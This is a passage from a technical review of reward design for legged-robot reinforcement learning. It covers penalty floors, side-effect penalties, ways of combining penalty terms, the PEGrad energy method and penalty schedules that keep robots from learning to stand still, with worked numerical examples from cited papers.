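| 0.4 | 0 m/s, 54 W | 0.46 m/s, 196 W | 0.45 m/s, 133 W |
| 0.5 | 0 m/s, 61 W | 0.63 m/s, 251 W | 0.55 m/s, 143 W |

With the heavier fixed weight, the robot stood still at every target speed. At a target of 0.5 metres per second, the robot trained with the floor would score about $0.5 - 0.003 \times 143 = 0.07$ per step under that weight, while the standing robot scored $-0.003 \times 61 = -0.18$, so standing was only a local optimum. At 0.1 metres per second, walking would score −0.28 and standing −0.11, so standing may have been the true optimum.

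The floor helped the robot past the local optimum because Bohez and colleagues started the multiplier at its maximum, so power use had almost no effect on early training. The robot first learned to reach the target speed using a lot of power, then used less as the multiplier fell. Hand-set schedules impose a similar order, but here the robot's speed determines when saving power begins to matter.

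A floor on average speed still lets the robot stand for part of an episode and run for the rest. Bohez and colleagues therefore trained a network to give each state its own multiplier, and applied the floor in every state. During training, the robot followed the target more closely than it did with a single multiplier, which made it swing between moving too slowly at low power and too fast at high power. But a floor in every state can be impossible to meet. A pendulum that hasn't swung up yet can't earn the reward for being upright, so the floor would have to vary with the state.

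The agent also has little reason to exceed the floor. In a humanoid walking task with a floor of 0.9 out of 1, reward in the second half of the episode was 0.903, compared with 0.990 under the task's original reward. So the designer has to set the floor at the performance they want.

The floor also has to be above the idle return. The Unitree robots receive 37% of their velocity reward for standing still when told to walk at 0.5 metres per second, so they would satisfy a floor of 30% without taking a step. Standing would then probably be the allowed policy with the lowest penalties.

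If the agent cannot reach the floor, the multiplier keeps growing, which can make training unstable. Bohez and colleagues cap it and rescale the objective to prevent this. At the cap, the agent pursues the task with almost no regard for effort, so the likely failure is wasteful movement. They saw something similar when they set a target of 0.6 metres per second for a robot trained on targets up to 0.5. It reached 0.56 metres per second using 774 watts, compared with 0.55 using 361 watts when the target was 0.5. At the higher target, the robot lengthened its stride so far that its legs collided with its body.

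An agent can still freeze under a floor if it never finds task reward, because a reward of zero stays zero whatever its weight. In Continuous Mountain Car, a floor would rule out idling as a solution but would not help the car find the flag. The Minitaur avoids this problem because it earns reward for its first slow steps.

### Penalties on side effects

Some penalties cover everything an agent changes in its surroundings, because a designer can't list every kind of damage in advance. Attainable utility preservation measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Relative reachability measures how much the agent has reduced its ability to reach other states. Both need a baseline, which can be what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

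As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates it, attainable utility preservation replaces the reward $R$ with

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)\rvert}{\text{scale}(s)},$$

where $a_0$ is the baseline action, here the null action, and $Q_i$ is the best return the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal $i$. The penalty for the null action is exactly zero. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, worth 10 if the agent does nothing and 8 if it acts, and the scale is 10. Acting then incurs a penalty of $0.2\lambda$. If it earns a reward of 1, it is worthwhile only when $\lambda$ is below 5. Gains in ability count as much as losses, so even a harmless action can incur a penalty if it makes the agent more capable.

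*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) compares acting with not acting at each step. An earlier baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted, can reward the agent for undoing its own work. The agent might save a vase from breaking, collect its reward and then break the vase to restore the expected outcome. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) found that the step-by-step baseline removed this incentive in small grid worlds, and that both measures performed well with it.

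Whether the agent still does its job depends on the penalty's weight. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a set of large simulated worlds where patterns of cells grow and change. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead. Turner and colleagues argue that caution is useful because an agent that preserves its options lets its designers correct a badly specified reward. An agent that does nothing also preserves those options, so the SafeLife result is better evidence than this argument that the penalty need not stop useful work.

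## Choosing weights and combining the terms

Designers set the weights by hand in most of the walking, grasping and driving systems described so far. A few simulated episodes can show in advance whether those weights favour standing still. The formula that combines the terms also matters, because the same penalties can leave a learner stuck doing nothing under one formula but not under another.

### Checks before training

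A designer needs to know the return from doing nothing, the return of a rough policy that does the job, and the return of a typical beginner, such as a barely trained network with exploration noise.

Suppose these policies average the following amounts per step, in episodes of equal length:

| Policy | Task reward | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Beginner | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
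| Rough but successful | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The rough policy scores higher than idling, so idling is at most a local optimum. Idling scores 0.22 more than the beginner, and this gap measures the beginner's incentive to stand still.

The designer can use the same three episodes to check any other overall penalty strength. If all the penalty weights are multiplied by $k$, the beginner scores $0.3 - 0.5k$ and the rough policy scores $0.9 - 0.6k$. Below $k = 0.56$, even the beginner scores higher than the idle policy. Above $k = 1.47$, the rough policy scores lower than the idle policy, so the reward itself is suspect. Between the two values, the learner has to score worse than the idle policy before it can score better, unless the weights start low.

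If episodes differ in length, the designer has to compare discounted returns over whole episodes. A beginner that falls after 50 steps loses 10 points in this example, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps loses 200.

Calculating the idle return can also show that a fix doesn't work. *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide to the legged_gym derivative LeggedGym-Ex, warns that a robot rewarded for forward speed "can just stand still". Its corrected version multiplies the speed by 1 if the commanded speed is above 0.1 metres per second and by 0 otherwise. That factor depends on the command, not on the robot's behaviour, so a standing robot earns zero under both versions.

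Posture rewards need the same check. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* gives a wheeled robot with propellers 0.5 per step for staying within 60 degrees of upright. Reaching the goal earns at least 1,000, so on these two terms alone the robot would have to stay upright for at least 2,000 steps to earn as much.

### What to record during training

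Total reward can rise because a robot is learning to walk or because it is learning to stop moving, and looking at each term separately helps tell which. If the penalties shrink while the task reward and the distance covered stay flat, the robot is probably learning to idle. If the spread of its actions is also shrinking, it is losing the exploration noise it would need to discover how to walk.

LeggedGym-Ex records each term automatically, but it divides the term's sum over the episode by the maximum episode length rather than the actual length. If a robot falls after 1 second of a 20-second episode, its recorded penalties are therefore a twentieth of their average while it was moving. Recording episode length as well helps the designer tell whether penalties shrank because the robot is moving more gently or because it is falling sooner.

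Distance traveled is rarely a reward term, so it needs to be recorded separately. The terrain curriculum that Rudin and colleagues used in 2021 provides a rough record, because it moves a robot to easier ground if the robot covers less than half the distance its commanded speed requires. A robot that ignores its commands and stands still ends up at the easiest level, so the failure is visible even when the robot's reward looks good.

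### Subtracting, clipping and multiplying

The obvious way to combine the terms is to subtract the penalties from the task reward. Some designers then replace negative totals with zero. Others instead multiply the task reward by $e^{-p}$, where $p$ is the sum of the penalties. The table applies all three methods to the example, with an extra row for a beginner that now moves slightly more smoothly.

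| Policy | Task reward | Penalties | Subtracted | Clipped | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Beginner | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Smoother beginner | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Rough but successful | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.49 |

Clipping shrinks the idle policy's lead over the beginner from 0.22 to 0.02 but doesn't reverse it. It also removes the gain from ending an episode early. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows that this gain creates a local optimum even on a simple pendulum. Under subtraction, a beginner with 100 steps left can avoid a loss of 20 by falling over, but under clipping it gets zero whether it falls or not.

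But the smoother beginner policy also gets zero, even though its penalties are a fifth lower. They would have to fall below 0.28 for it to score higher than the idle policy.

Clipping is also applied to each step separately. Suppose a jerky robot scores 0.3 on half its steps and −0.7 on the other half. It averages −0.2 under subtraction but 0.15 under clipping, well above the idle policy. This can help the robot keep moving early in training. However, a violent landing can reduce the robot's total reward by no more than that step's reward, so the robot has little reason to avoid rare, heavy impacts.

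legged_gym uses the clipped form, though Rudin and colleagues describe the reward in their paper only as a weighted sum of nine terms. In the derived codebase, the clipping step is a single line of code at the end of the reward calculation, and LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* lists it as switched on by default. Someone who rebuilt the reward from the paper alone would get the subtracted form, which can behave quite differently early in training.

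Some recent work still clips negative rewards to zero. *SafeExplorer* (2026) does this for a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, and the step on which the robot falls also scores zero. A robot that would have earned nothing on its remaining steps therefore loses nothing by falling. *Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains robots of many shapes to walk, clips the other reward terms first and then adds a reward for staying alive. A robot that falls therefore loses the survival reward from later steps, even if the rest of its reward would have been zero.

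A designer can also cap one penalty instead of the total. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) trained a two-link pendulum and a robot arm to hold a target position, with a penalty on squared velocity. Performance collapsed when the weight on that penalty was large. Capping only the velocity penalty restored much of the performance, and did not reduce it when the weight was small. All speeds above the cap receive the same penalty, so the learner can't distinguish them by that term, but it still gets full information from the other terms. The impact sigmoid for the robot hand instead changed the penalty for small values, keeping it close to zero for small impacts.

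The same paper found that its tasks didn't need a velocity penalty as long as the reward specified a target for every joint. When a penalty causes problems, training without it is worth testing.

### Multiplying in practice

Ji, Mun and colleagues used the multiplied form for Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot. Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, give the reward as

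$$r = r_{\text{pos}} \times e^{0.2\, r_{\text{neg}}},$$

where $r_{\text{pos}}$ is the sum of the positive terms and $r_{\text{neg}}$ is the weighted sum of the penalties, which is negative. The result is always positive, so the robot never gains by ending an episode early.

In *Walk These Ways*, Margolis and Agrawal (2022) used the same form with a factor of 0.02 for a controller that can walk in many styles. They were concerned that a robot might abandon its task or end the episode early if penalties overwhelmed the task reward. With multiplication, the robot always gets some reward for progress, and it gets more when it moves well.

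The factor in the exponent is also a weight, and a designer can't copy it from one reward to another. With Ji and colleagues' numbers, torques of 10 newton-metres at all twelve joints reduce the reward by about 13%. With the numbers printed in *Walk These Ways*, the same torques would reduce it by only 0.05%, which suggests the code scales the terms differently from the paper.

Multiplication helps most when the idle policy earns almost no task reward. Suppose a moving robot earns task reward $m$ and incurs penalty $p$, while an idle one earns $b$ and incurs no penalty. Moving then scores higher under subtraction when $p < m - b$, and under multiplication when $p < \ln(m/b)$. For the beginner in the example, these limits are 0.28 and 2.7. If the idle policy earned 0.25 instead of 0.02, they would fall to 0.05 and 0.18, and multiplication would offer much less protection against idling.

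Ji and colleagues' reward is high even for a robot that stands still. It gives up to 3 for matching the commanded velocity and up to 3 for matching the commanded turning speed. A robot that stands still when told to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second gets 1.1 for velocity and the full 3 for turning speed, or 68% of what a perfect walker gets before penalties. Walking therefore scores higher than standing still only if it adds less than about 1.9 to the weighted penalties.

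This evidently left enough room for fast running, since the real robot reached 3.75 metres per second. The velocity reward is also wide, so even the robot's first slow steps raise it noticeably.

When penalties multiply the task reward, harm can never outweigh the task, because even the largest penalty can only reduce a step's reward to zero. The penalties also shrink with the task reward, so a robot that gets no task reward can thrash about without lowering its reward. Ji and colleagues handle the worst outcomes separately, with a penalty of 10 when any part of the robot other than its knees and feet touches something.

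### Rewarding economy instead of penalising waste

A designer can also replace each penalty with a bounded reward for keeping the penalized quantity low. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. Its reward for low power use is $e^{-P/\mu}$, where $P$ is mechanical power and $\mu$ sets how quickly the reward falls as power rises.

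They made every reward term positive because their training method enforces safety limits by multiplying the whole reward by $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ grows with the violation. If the reward is −0.2 and a violation sets $\delta$ to 0.5, the reward rises to −0.1, so the learner gains by breaking the limit. When every term is positive, a violation can only lower the reward.

Economy rewards still favour idling, because a motionless robot receives them in full. If the running example rewards economy with $w e^{-p}$, the beginner gets $0.3 + 0.61w$ and the idle policy gets $0.02 + w$, so idling scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.71. But however clumsy the robot is, the economy reward can change its score by at most $w$, whereas a subtracted penalty has no limit. If $w$ is below 0.28, any robot that earns a task reward of 0.3 scores higher than the idle policy.

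Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also reward stability, but only while at least three feet are on the ground. This favours standing over trotting, because a trotting robot lifts two feet at a time and loses the reward at every stride. Their robot still walked to targets up to 2.5 metres away and brought its gripper to within 3.2 centimetres of them on average, so the task reward was evidently large enough to outweigh the terms that favour standing.

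### Energy per distance

One weight on power rarely suits every speed, which is why some designers penalise energy per metre instead. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures efficiency by the cost of transport,

$$\text{CoT} = \frac{P}{m g v},$$

which is power divided by the robot's weight and its speed. For a trotting robot, this was 1.09 at 0.5 metres per second and 1.16 at 2 metres per second. Energy per metre therefore rose by only 6%, but power rose more than fourfold. A penalty on power that gently improves a slow walk can be four times as strong at a run, while the reward for following the command stays the same.

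In *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, the energy term is

$$\alpha \exp\left(-\frac{P}{1000\,|v| + 500\,|\omega|}\right),$$

where $v$ is forward speed, $\omega$ is turning speed and $\alpha$ is the weight. With $\alpha = 1$, a Unitree Go1 changed from walking to trotting as its commanded speed rose, without any instructions about gait. With $\alpha = 0$, it bounced along at every speed.

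The weight still matters. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the robot stopped moving when told to go faster than 1.9 metres per second. The formula alone doesn't quite explain this, because a 15 kg robot with a cost of transport of 1.1 uses about 160 joules per metre and keeps 85% of the energy reward, so walking at 2 metres per second should score well above standing. But the total is also multiplied by a factor for collisions, jerky actions and tilt. If that factor removed more than about 28% of the walking robot's reward, standing would score higher; otherwise, standing was only a local optimum.

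Dividing power by speed causes problems near a standstill. For a motionless robot, energy per metre is zero divided by zero. As soon as the robot starts to move, its power rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so the ratio jumps almost at once to its walking value. A penalty on power alone would start near zero and grow gradually.

The same division can help early in training, when the robot's actions are noisy. Suppose a robot uses 20 watts jittering on the spot and drifts at 0.01 metres per second. Its energy term is $0.14\alpha$. If it used the same power to move at 0.1 metres per second, the term would be $0.82\alpha$. The reward therefore favours progress over jittering, although it also favours complete stillness.

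Designers control the ratio in several ways. Ma and colleagues count only speed in the commanded direction, so that sidestepping doesn't make the robot look efficient, and set a minimum of 0.1 metres per second for the speed in the denominator. For a 15 kg robot using 10 watts at 0.01 metres per second, this minimum reduces the calculated cost of transport from 6.8 to 0.68. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) adds a small constant to the formula and gives the energy term a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for following commands.

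Adding a small constant to the denominator does not always stop an efficiency reward from favouring a robot that barely moves. The LeggedGym-Ex guide offers a reward equal to forward speed divided by the sum of power and 0.01. A robot walking at 1 metre per second on 100 watts earns about 0.01 before weighting. One that drifts forward at 0.01 metres per second on 0.1 watts earns about 0.09, nine times as much.

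### Saving energy without a weight

All these formulas need a weight for energy. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry et al., 2025) proposes PEGrad, a method that doesn't need one, after showing why a fixed weight is hard to choose. A simulated dog trained to run did about as well with a weight of 0.01 as with none, but at 0.1 it crawled. A weight of 0.1 worked well when the task was to walk, and a humanoid learning to sit did equally well with either weight.

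PEGrad trains two critics, one for the task and one for energy. Each gives a gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters for the fastest improvement on its own objective. Call them $g_R$ for the task and $g_E$ for energy saving. The method removes from $g_E$ whatever part lies along $g_R$:

$$g_\perp = g_E - \frac{g_R \cdot g_E}{g_R \cdot g_R}\, g_R.$$

If what remains is longer than $g_R$, the method shortens it to the same length. It then adds the two together.

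Suppose a policy has two parameters, with task gradient $g_R = (2, 0)$ and energy gradient $g_E = (-3, 4)$. A fixed weight $\lambda$ gives the update $(2 - 3\lambda,\ 4\lambda)$, which makes the policy worse at the task if $\lambda$ is above two thirds. The gradients change throughout training, so the largest safe weight changes too. PEGrad removes the component of $g_E$ that opposes $g_R$, leaving $(0, 4)$, and shortens the result to $(0, 2)$. The update is then $(2, 2)$, so the policy improves at the task as fast as it would without the energy term.

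The length limit matters most early in training, when the learner has found little task reward, because $g_R$ then tends to be small and the limit keeps the energy update small as well. Peri and colleagues compared PEGrad with a variant that has no such limit and removes the part of $g_E$ along $g_R$ only when the two gradients conflict. On four humanoid tasks, the variant earned almost no reward, and the robot fell over while barely using its motors. They suspect the missing limit was the cause. This is plausible because the other change only matters when the gradients don't conflict, and a small step along $g_E$ shouldn't harm the task then.

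The protection is approximate because it relies on very small steps and exact gradients, while real training takes larger steps and estimates gradients from samples. The optimiser may also rescale each parameter separately, which changes the direction of the update.

In simulated tests on ten tasks with three runs each, PEGrad used 64% less energy on average than training without an energy objective, at similar task performance. "Energy" means the sum of the absolute motor torques, which the researchers chose as a stand-in for battery current. PEGrad's advantage over the best fixed weights was smaller, but on four of the six tasks with four-legged bodies, it achieved a combination of reward and torque that none of the fixed weights matched. On humanoid walking and running, training was faster with either PEGrad or a fixed weight of 0.1 than with the baseline, so effort penalties don't always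 slow learning.

Peri and colleagues then tested the method on a real Unitree Go2. The table shows the average current and torque on a rubber floor, with a commanded walking speed of 0.5 metres per second. The paper labels the current in milliamperes, but amperes would fit the robot's battery life of one to four hours.

| Controller | Current, standing | Current, walking | Torque, walking (newton-metres) |
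|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's | 4.03 | 6.46 | 4.58 |
| Trained, no torque penalty | 3.47 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Trained, hand-tuned torque penalty | 2.39 | 7.04 | 4.68 |
| Trained with PEGrad | 2.53 | 5.65 | 3.94 |

While walking, PEGrad drew about 20% less current than the policy with the hand-tuned penalty and 13% less than the manufacturer's controller. While standing, it did about as well as the hand-tuned policy. The robot without a torque penalty made large jumps, so the researchers left it out of the walking test.

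Outdoors, the saving over the hand-tuned policy was about 25% on concrete and 8% on grass, with two trials on each surface. But the policies sometimes walked more slowly than commanded in these trials. Measuring current over time makes a slow robot look efficient, so energy per metre would have been a fairer comparison.

PEGrad removes only one of the many weights in a reward. The Go2's reward still had hand-set weights for following commands, tilting, bouncing and resembling the manufacturer's gait. Without the reward for a natural gait, the robots found odd ways to save torque. One stood as tall as it could and took short, rapid steps, and another dragged two of its legs. The method also needs a second critic and a second gradient calculation, which lengthened training from 7.6 to 8.4 hours on one system and left training time unchanged on another.

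PEGrad also always ranks any improvement at the task above any saving of energy, so it can't give up a little walking speed to halve the power. Requiring only a minimum task return allows that trade, but the designer has to choose the minimum.

### When stopping is right

Every change that makes idling less attractive can also keep a robot moving when it should stop. For walking robots, the command usually determines which behaviour is correct. Ji and colleagues set the commanded speed to zero in 10% of their training runs so that the robot would learn to stand still, and under that command they also reward it for keeping its feet on the ground. LeggedGym-Ex recommends similar conditions, such as rewarding long steps only when the commanded speed is above 0.2 metres per second and penalising movement only when it is below that. The idle return is then high when the robot should stand and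 low when it should walk, so a designer should calculate it separately for each case.

Choosing weights is harder when the robot has to judge for itself whether it can cross an obstacle. *Light-Loco-Parkour* rewarded speed instead of progress towards a goal because the robots that halted in front of balance beams couldn't track their position. Rewarding speed is useful if the robot can learn to cross. If no robot could cross the beam, the reward would still favour stepping forward unless the penalty for falling outweighed it.

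The multiplied form has the same weakness. If standing still earns nothing, any movement that earns some task reward scores higher, and a fall or crash lowers the total only by the reward the robot would have earned afterwards, plus any fixed penalty the designer adds. PEGrad would be a poor choice for collisions because it would prioritize any gain in speed over avoiding a crash.

Subtracting penalties from the task reward causes trouble for beginners, but it lets the designer assign a reward of 1 to a trip and a penalty of 999 to a crash. The final reward should probably keep that form when the designer knows how much harm matters relative to the task and sometimes wants the agent not to go.

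## Raising penalties as the agent learns

A designer can keep the subtracted form for the final reward but make the penalties smaller early in training. A penalty schedule does this by multiplying them by a factor $k$ that starts small and rises towards 1. The agent learns the task while clumsy movement reduces its reward only slightly, and by the end it trains on the reward the designer intended.

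Moving scores higher than idling only while $k$ is below a limit, which rises as the agent improves. In the example used to compare reward formulas, the limit is 0.56 for the beginner and 1.47 for the rough but successful policy. A schedule for $k$ keeps the agent moving if it stays below this limit throughout training.

### The ANYmal schedule

Hwangbo and colleagues used a schedule to stop ANYmal from settling into a stand. The factor starts at 0.3, and each training iteration updates it:

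$$k \leftarrow k^{0.997}.$$

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power just below 1 makes it slightly larger but keeps it below 1. After $j$ iterations the factor is $0.3^{(0.997^j)}$.

| Iterations | Factor $k$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |

The factor multiplies every penalty except the one that defines the task, which is velocity error for walking and body orientation for getting up after a fall. It also scales the random disturbances, so they are weaker at the start. At full strength, the penalty for thrashing the legs would be 3.2 points per second, but at the start it is only about 1 point per second, less than the robot could gain by walking well.

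Hwangbo and colleagues chose the factor's starting value to keep the robot from standing still early in training, and they report that a designer can tune it by watching the first hundred iterations. The factor rises by only 0.11 in that time, so if the robot still isn't moving by then, the starting value is a more likely cause than the rate of increase.

The exponent determines how fast the penalties rise. It was chosen so that the factor would reach about 0.9 or more by the end of training. With an exponent of 0.997, reaching 0.9 takes around 810 iterations, so the designer has to guess how long training will last. If training stops when the factor is 0.9, the robot has never faced the penalties at more than 90% of their written strength.

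Hwangbo and colleagues used the same two numbers for walking, fast running and getting up. They suspect that many other rising curves would work about as well, but they give no figures comparing training with and without the schedule.

### Ramps that follow the clock

*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a simpler schedule for a small four-legged robot. The robot tended to stand still instead of following its velocity commands, so the researchers multiplied all the penalties by a factor that rises linearly from 0 to 1. At the start, the robot is rewarded for following the command and isn't penalized for how it moves.

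A separate, slower ramp controls the sensor noise and the size of the velocity commands. The researchers found that this worked better than using one factor for everything.

Gradually increasing the commanded speeds makes standing still more attractive early in training. The velocity reward falls off as $\exp(-\text{error}^2)$, where the error combines forward, sideways and turning speed. A robot that never moves collects about 32% of the maximum over the full range of commands, and about 72% when the commands are half as large. Since the penalties rise faster than the commands, they approach full strength while a motionless robot can still earn much of the reward. But the robot's first small movements also earn more when the commands are slow, and the robot did learn to walk.

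### Ramps that follow performance

A schedule can also tie the penalties to the agent's performance. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trained a separate policy for each of about a thousand simulated robots with two, four or six legs, too many to tune by hand. Although the paper describes the penalties as rising linearly from zero, the factor that scales them goes up by 0.01 only after an episode in which the robot does not fall and its average velocity error stays below 0.4 metres per second. After any other episode, the factor goes down by 0.01.

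Since the steps up and down are equal, the factor rises only if the robot passes more than half its episodes. A robot that always passes reaches full penalties after 100 episodes. One that passes 60% of the time gains 0.002 per episode on average and needs about 500. The four-legged robots trained for about 420 full-length episodes in each simulated copy, so a robot with a 60% pass rate would probably never face the full penalties.

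A robot that stands still also passes the test whenever its commanded speed is below 0.4 metres per second. If most commands were that slow, the penalties would rise even though the robot had not learned to walk.

According to the paper, the ramp also makes training less sensitive to the exact penalty weights. It offers no comparison to show this, but one set of weights worked for all the robots, and the researchers changed only four weights for the humanoids, to improve their gait. *Shape Your Body* also uses a performance-based factor, but applies it to the survival rewards as well as the penalties. A standing robot therefore gets no bonus for staying upright at the start of training, which lowers the return from doing nothing when the learner is weakest.

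Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *GeCCo*, measured performance in a way that a motionless robot can't satisfy for long. Their ANYmal robot follows a plan of footholds in stages, each of which gives some or all of the feet new targets. Completing at least 10 stages in an episode raises the difficulty by one level, completing fewer than 5 lowers it by one, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. The penalties for putting a foot in the wrong place or lifting it too soon start at zero and grow by 0.25 with each level, so an ordinary bad episode of 5 to 9 stages doesn't change them.

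If this robot freezes, it completes few stages and its contact penalties shrink. The episode also ends if the robot makes no progress for 8 seconds, so it can't keep collecting the large rewards for staying alive and holding its body at the right height. But the penalties for energy use and abrupt actions have fixed weights, and Atanassov and colleagues did not test training without the ramp.

Some humanoid researchers measure learning by episode length. In *OmniH2O* (2024), which teaches a humanoid to copy a person's movements, the penalty factor shrinks by 0.01% when episodes average fewer than 40 steps and grows by 0.01% when they average more than 120. *Hold My Beer* (2025), on walking while keeping the hands steady, applies the same decrease below 0.4 seconds and the same increase above 2.1 seconds. Its factor starts at 0.5 and takes at least 6,900 updates to reach its maximum of 1.

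Episode length shows whether a humanoid has stopped falling over, which is a sensible first concern. But episodes are also long when the robot only balances on the spot, so its penalties keep rising, and each increase makes taking a first step less worthwhile.

| Schedule | Penalty factor at the start | What raises it | Effect of standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues | 0.3 | Each training iteration | Penalties keep rising |
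| *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* | 0 | Each training iteration | Penalties keep rising |
| *Hold My Beer* | 0.5 | Long episodes | Penalties keep rising |
| *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* | 0 | Episodes with no fall and a small velocity error | Penalties fall, unless most commands are slow |
| Atanassov and colleagues | 0, for contact penalties | Completed stages | Penalties fall |

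### Training with and without a schedule

Most of these papers claim that the schedule helps without measuring its effect. The Solo12 researchers compared different versions, training each three times, but they show the results only as curves. Without the ramp, the robot learned more slowly, varied more between runs and ended with a lower reward. It kept its penalties low but followed its commands poorly, as one would expect of a robot that hardly moves. A robot trained on velocity alone followed its commands well but didn't learn to avoid what the penalties were meant to discourage.

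The best figures come from Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*. They combine a task reward with a behaviour reward for qualities such as smoothness and low effort:

$$r = (1-w)\, r_{\text{task}} + w\, r_{\text{behaviour}}.$$

The weight $w$ stays at zero until the task reward stops improving, then rises to its final value over 200,000 steps. The table compares this schedule with using the final weight from the start, using three random seeds per setting.

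| Simulated tasks | Final weight $w$ | Measure | Full reward from the start | Task first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks with a robot arm | 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot avoiding obstacles | Average of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| Twelve standard control tasks | 0.5 | Task reward, at most 1 | 0.419 | 0.594 |

On the twelve control tasks, the combined reward also rose, from 0.637 to 0.690. With both parts weighted equally, these figures imply that the behaviour reward fell from about 0.86 to 0.79. The agents trained on the full reward from the start moved more smoothly and did less of the task. This is consistent with some of them having learned to keep still, although Freitag and colleagues do not report how many did.

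The gains were uneven. On a task where a robot finger must spin an object, agents trained on the full reward learned nothing, while those that learned the task first did it almost perfectly. In some other environments, the combined reward was lower with the schedule. This happened mostly where agents earned little task reward with or without the schedule, so those without it scored higher by collecting the behaviour reward. Freitag and colleagues conclude that the schedule helps most when an agent can learn the task but the behaviour terms discourage the exploration it needs.

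Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2025) added reward terms in three stages while training a policy for automated trucks, and found the approach largely ineffective. Adding terms in stages can only help if those terms were what stopped the agent from learning.

### Ramps that outrun the learner

A fixed schedule raises the penalty regardless of how fast the agent learns. Suppose the limit on $k$ in the running example rises steadily from 0.56 to 1.47 over 1,000 iterations. The ANYmal schedule stays below it the whole time. If the same improvement takes 3,000 iterations, the schedule is above the limit from around iteration 370 to about iteration 1,390, and standing still scores higher than moving during that period. An agent that stops moving also stops improving, so the limit may never rise back above the schedule.

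One version in the Solo12 comparison fits this pattern. The penalties rose as usual, but the robot trained on rough ground from the beginning instead of only near the end. It incurred low penalties and followed commands poorly, much like the robot trained without a penalty ramp. Rough ground probably slowed its progress while the penalties rose on schedule.

Freitag and colleagues varied when they introduced the behaviour reward. Starting it after 250,000 steps gave worse results than starting it after 500,000 or a million, though still much better than using the full reward throughout. Once the agents had learned the task, the exact timing made little difference. The speed of the change also mattered little, though slower ramps did slightly better. These results agree with Hwangbo and colleagues' guess that the shape of the curve matters little, and suggest that designers should worry mainly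 about starting too early.

A rule that waits for a fixed level of performance may never trigger. Freitag and colleagues found this with two of their rules in a simulated swimming task, including one that waited for the task reward to reach 0.5, because the agent never performed well enough. Those agents scored well on the task reward only because the behaviour reward was never added.

The preferred rule raises the penalty only after the task reward levels off at any value more than 1.5 times what random actions earned. The minimum excludes agents that haven't begun to learn, whose reward curves are also flat.

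### Critics that learned from old weights

Changing the penalties also changes the return the critic should predict. A beginner's typical step, with a task reward of 0.3 and penalties of 0.5, has a total reward of 0.15 when $k$ is 0.3 and −0.2 when $k$ is 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a difference of 0.35 at every step adds up to as much as 35 in the return, so a sudden switch would make the critic's predictions badly wrong.

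When the penalty weight changes, the critic's value estimates become outdated, mostly for movement, because an idle agent incurs no penalties at any weight. When penalties rise, the critic overestimates the value of moving for a while, which delays the effect of the increase. When a performance-based schedule lowers them to help a struggling agent, the critic still predicts heavy penalties for moving, so the agent may stay idle longer than the new reward justifies.

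Algorithms that reuse old experience face a further problem, because the stored rewards were calculated with the weights used at the time. Freitag and colleagues store the task and behaviour rewards separately and recompute the total with the current weight whenever the algorithm uses a sample. When they instead deleted the old samples at the switch, training became less steady. Resetting the policy and critic networks badly disrupted training at first, but performance recovered to a similar final level. These tests covered only two tasks with two seeds each, and none trained a critic on outdated rewards, so they do not measure how much harm such rewards would do.

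Algorithms that discard their data after each update avoid stale samples, but their critic network still has to adjust as the penalty changes. *Shape Your Body* gives the critic the current penalty factor as an input, so it can learn different predictions for different penalties. This is particularly useful when the factor can fall as well as rise.

### Habits that are hard to undo

Weak early penalties can also teach an agent a way of moving that earns too little reward once the penalties rise. Kordos and colleagues' robot, for example, moved by bounding when its reward had no energy penalty. The table uses invented figures for a robot that can bound or trot to show how such a habit could lead back to idling.

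| Behaviour | Task reward | Full penalties | Total at $k=0$ | Total at $k=0.3$ | Total at $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bounding | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | −0.10 |
| A clumsy mixture of the two gaits | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.26 | −0.30 |
| Trotting | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

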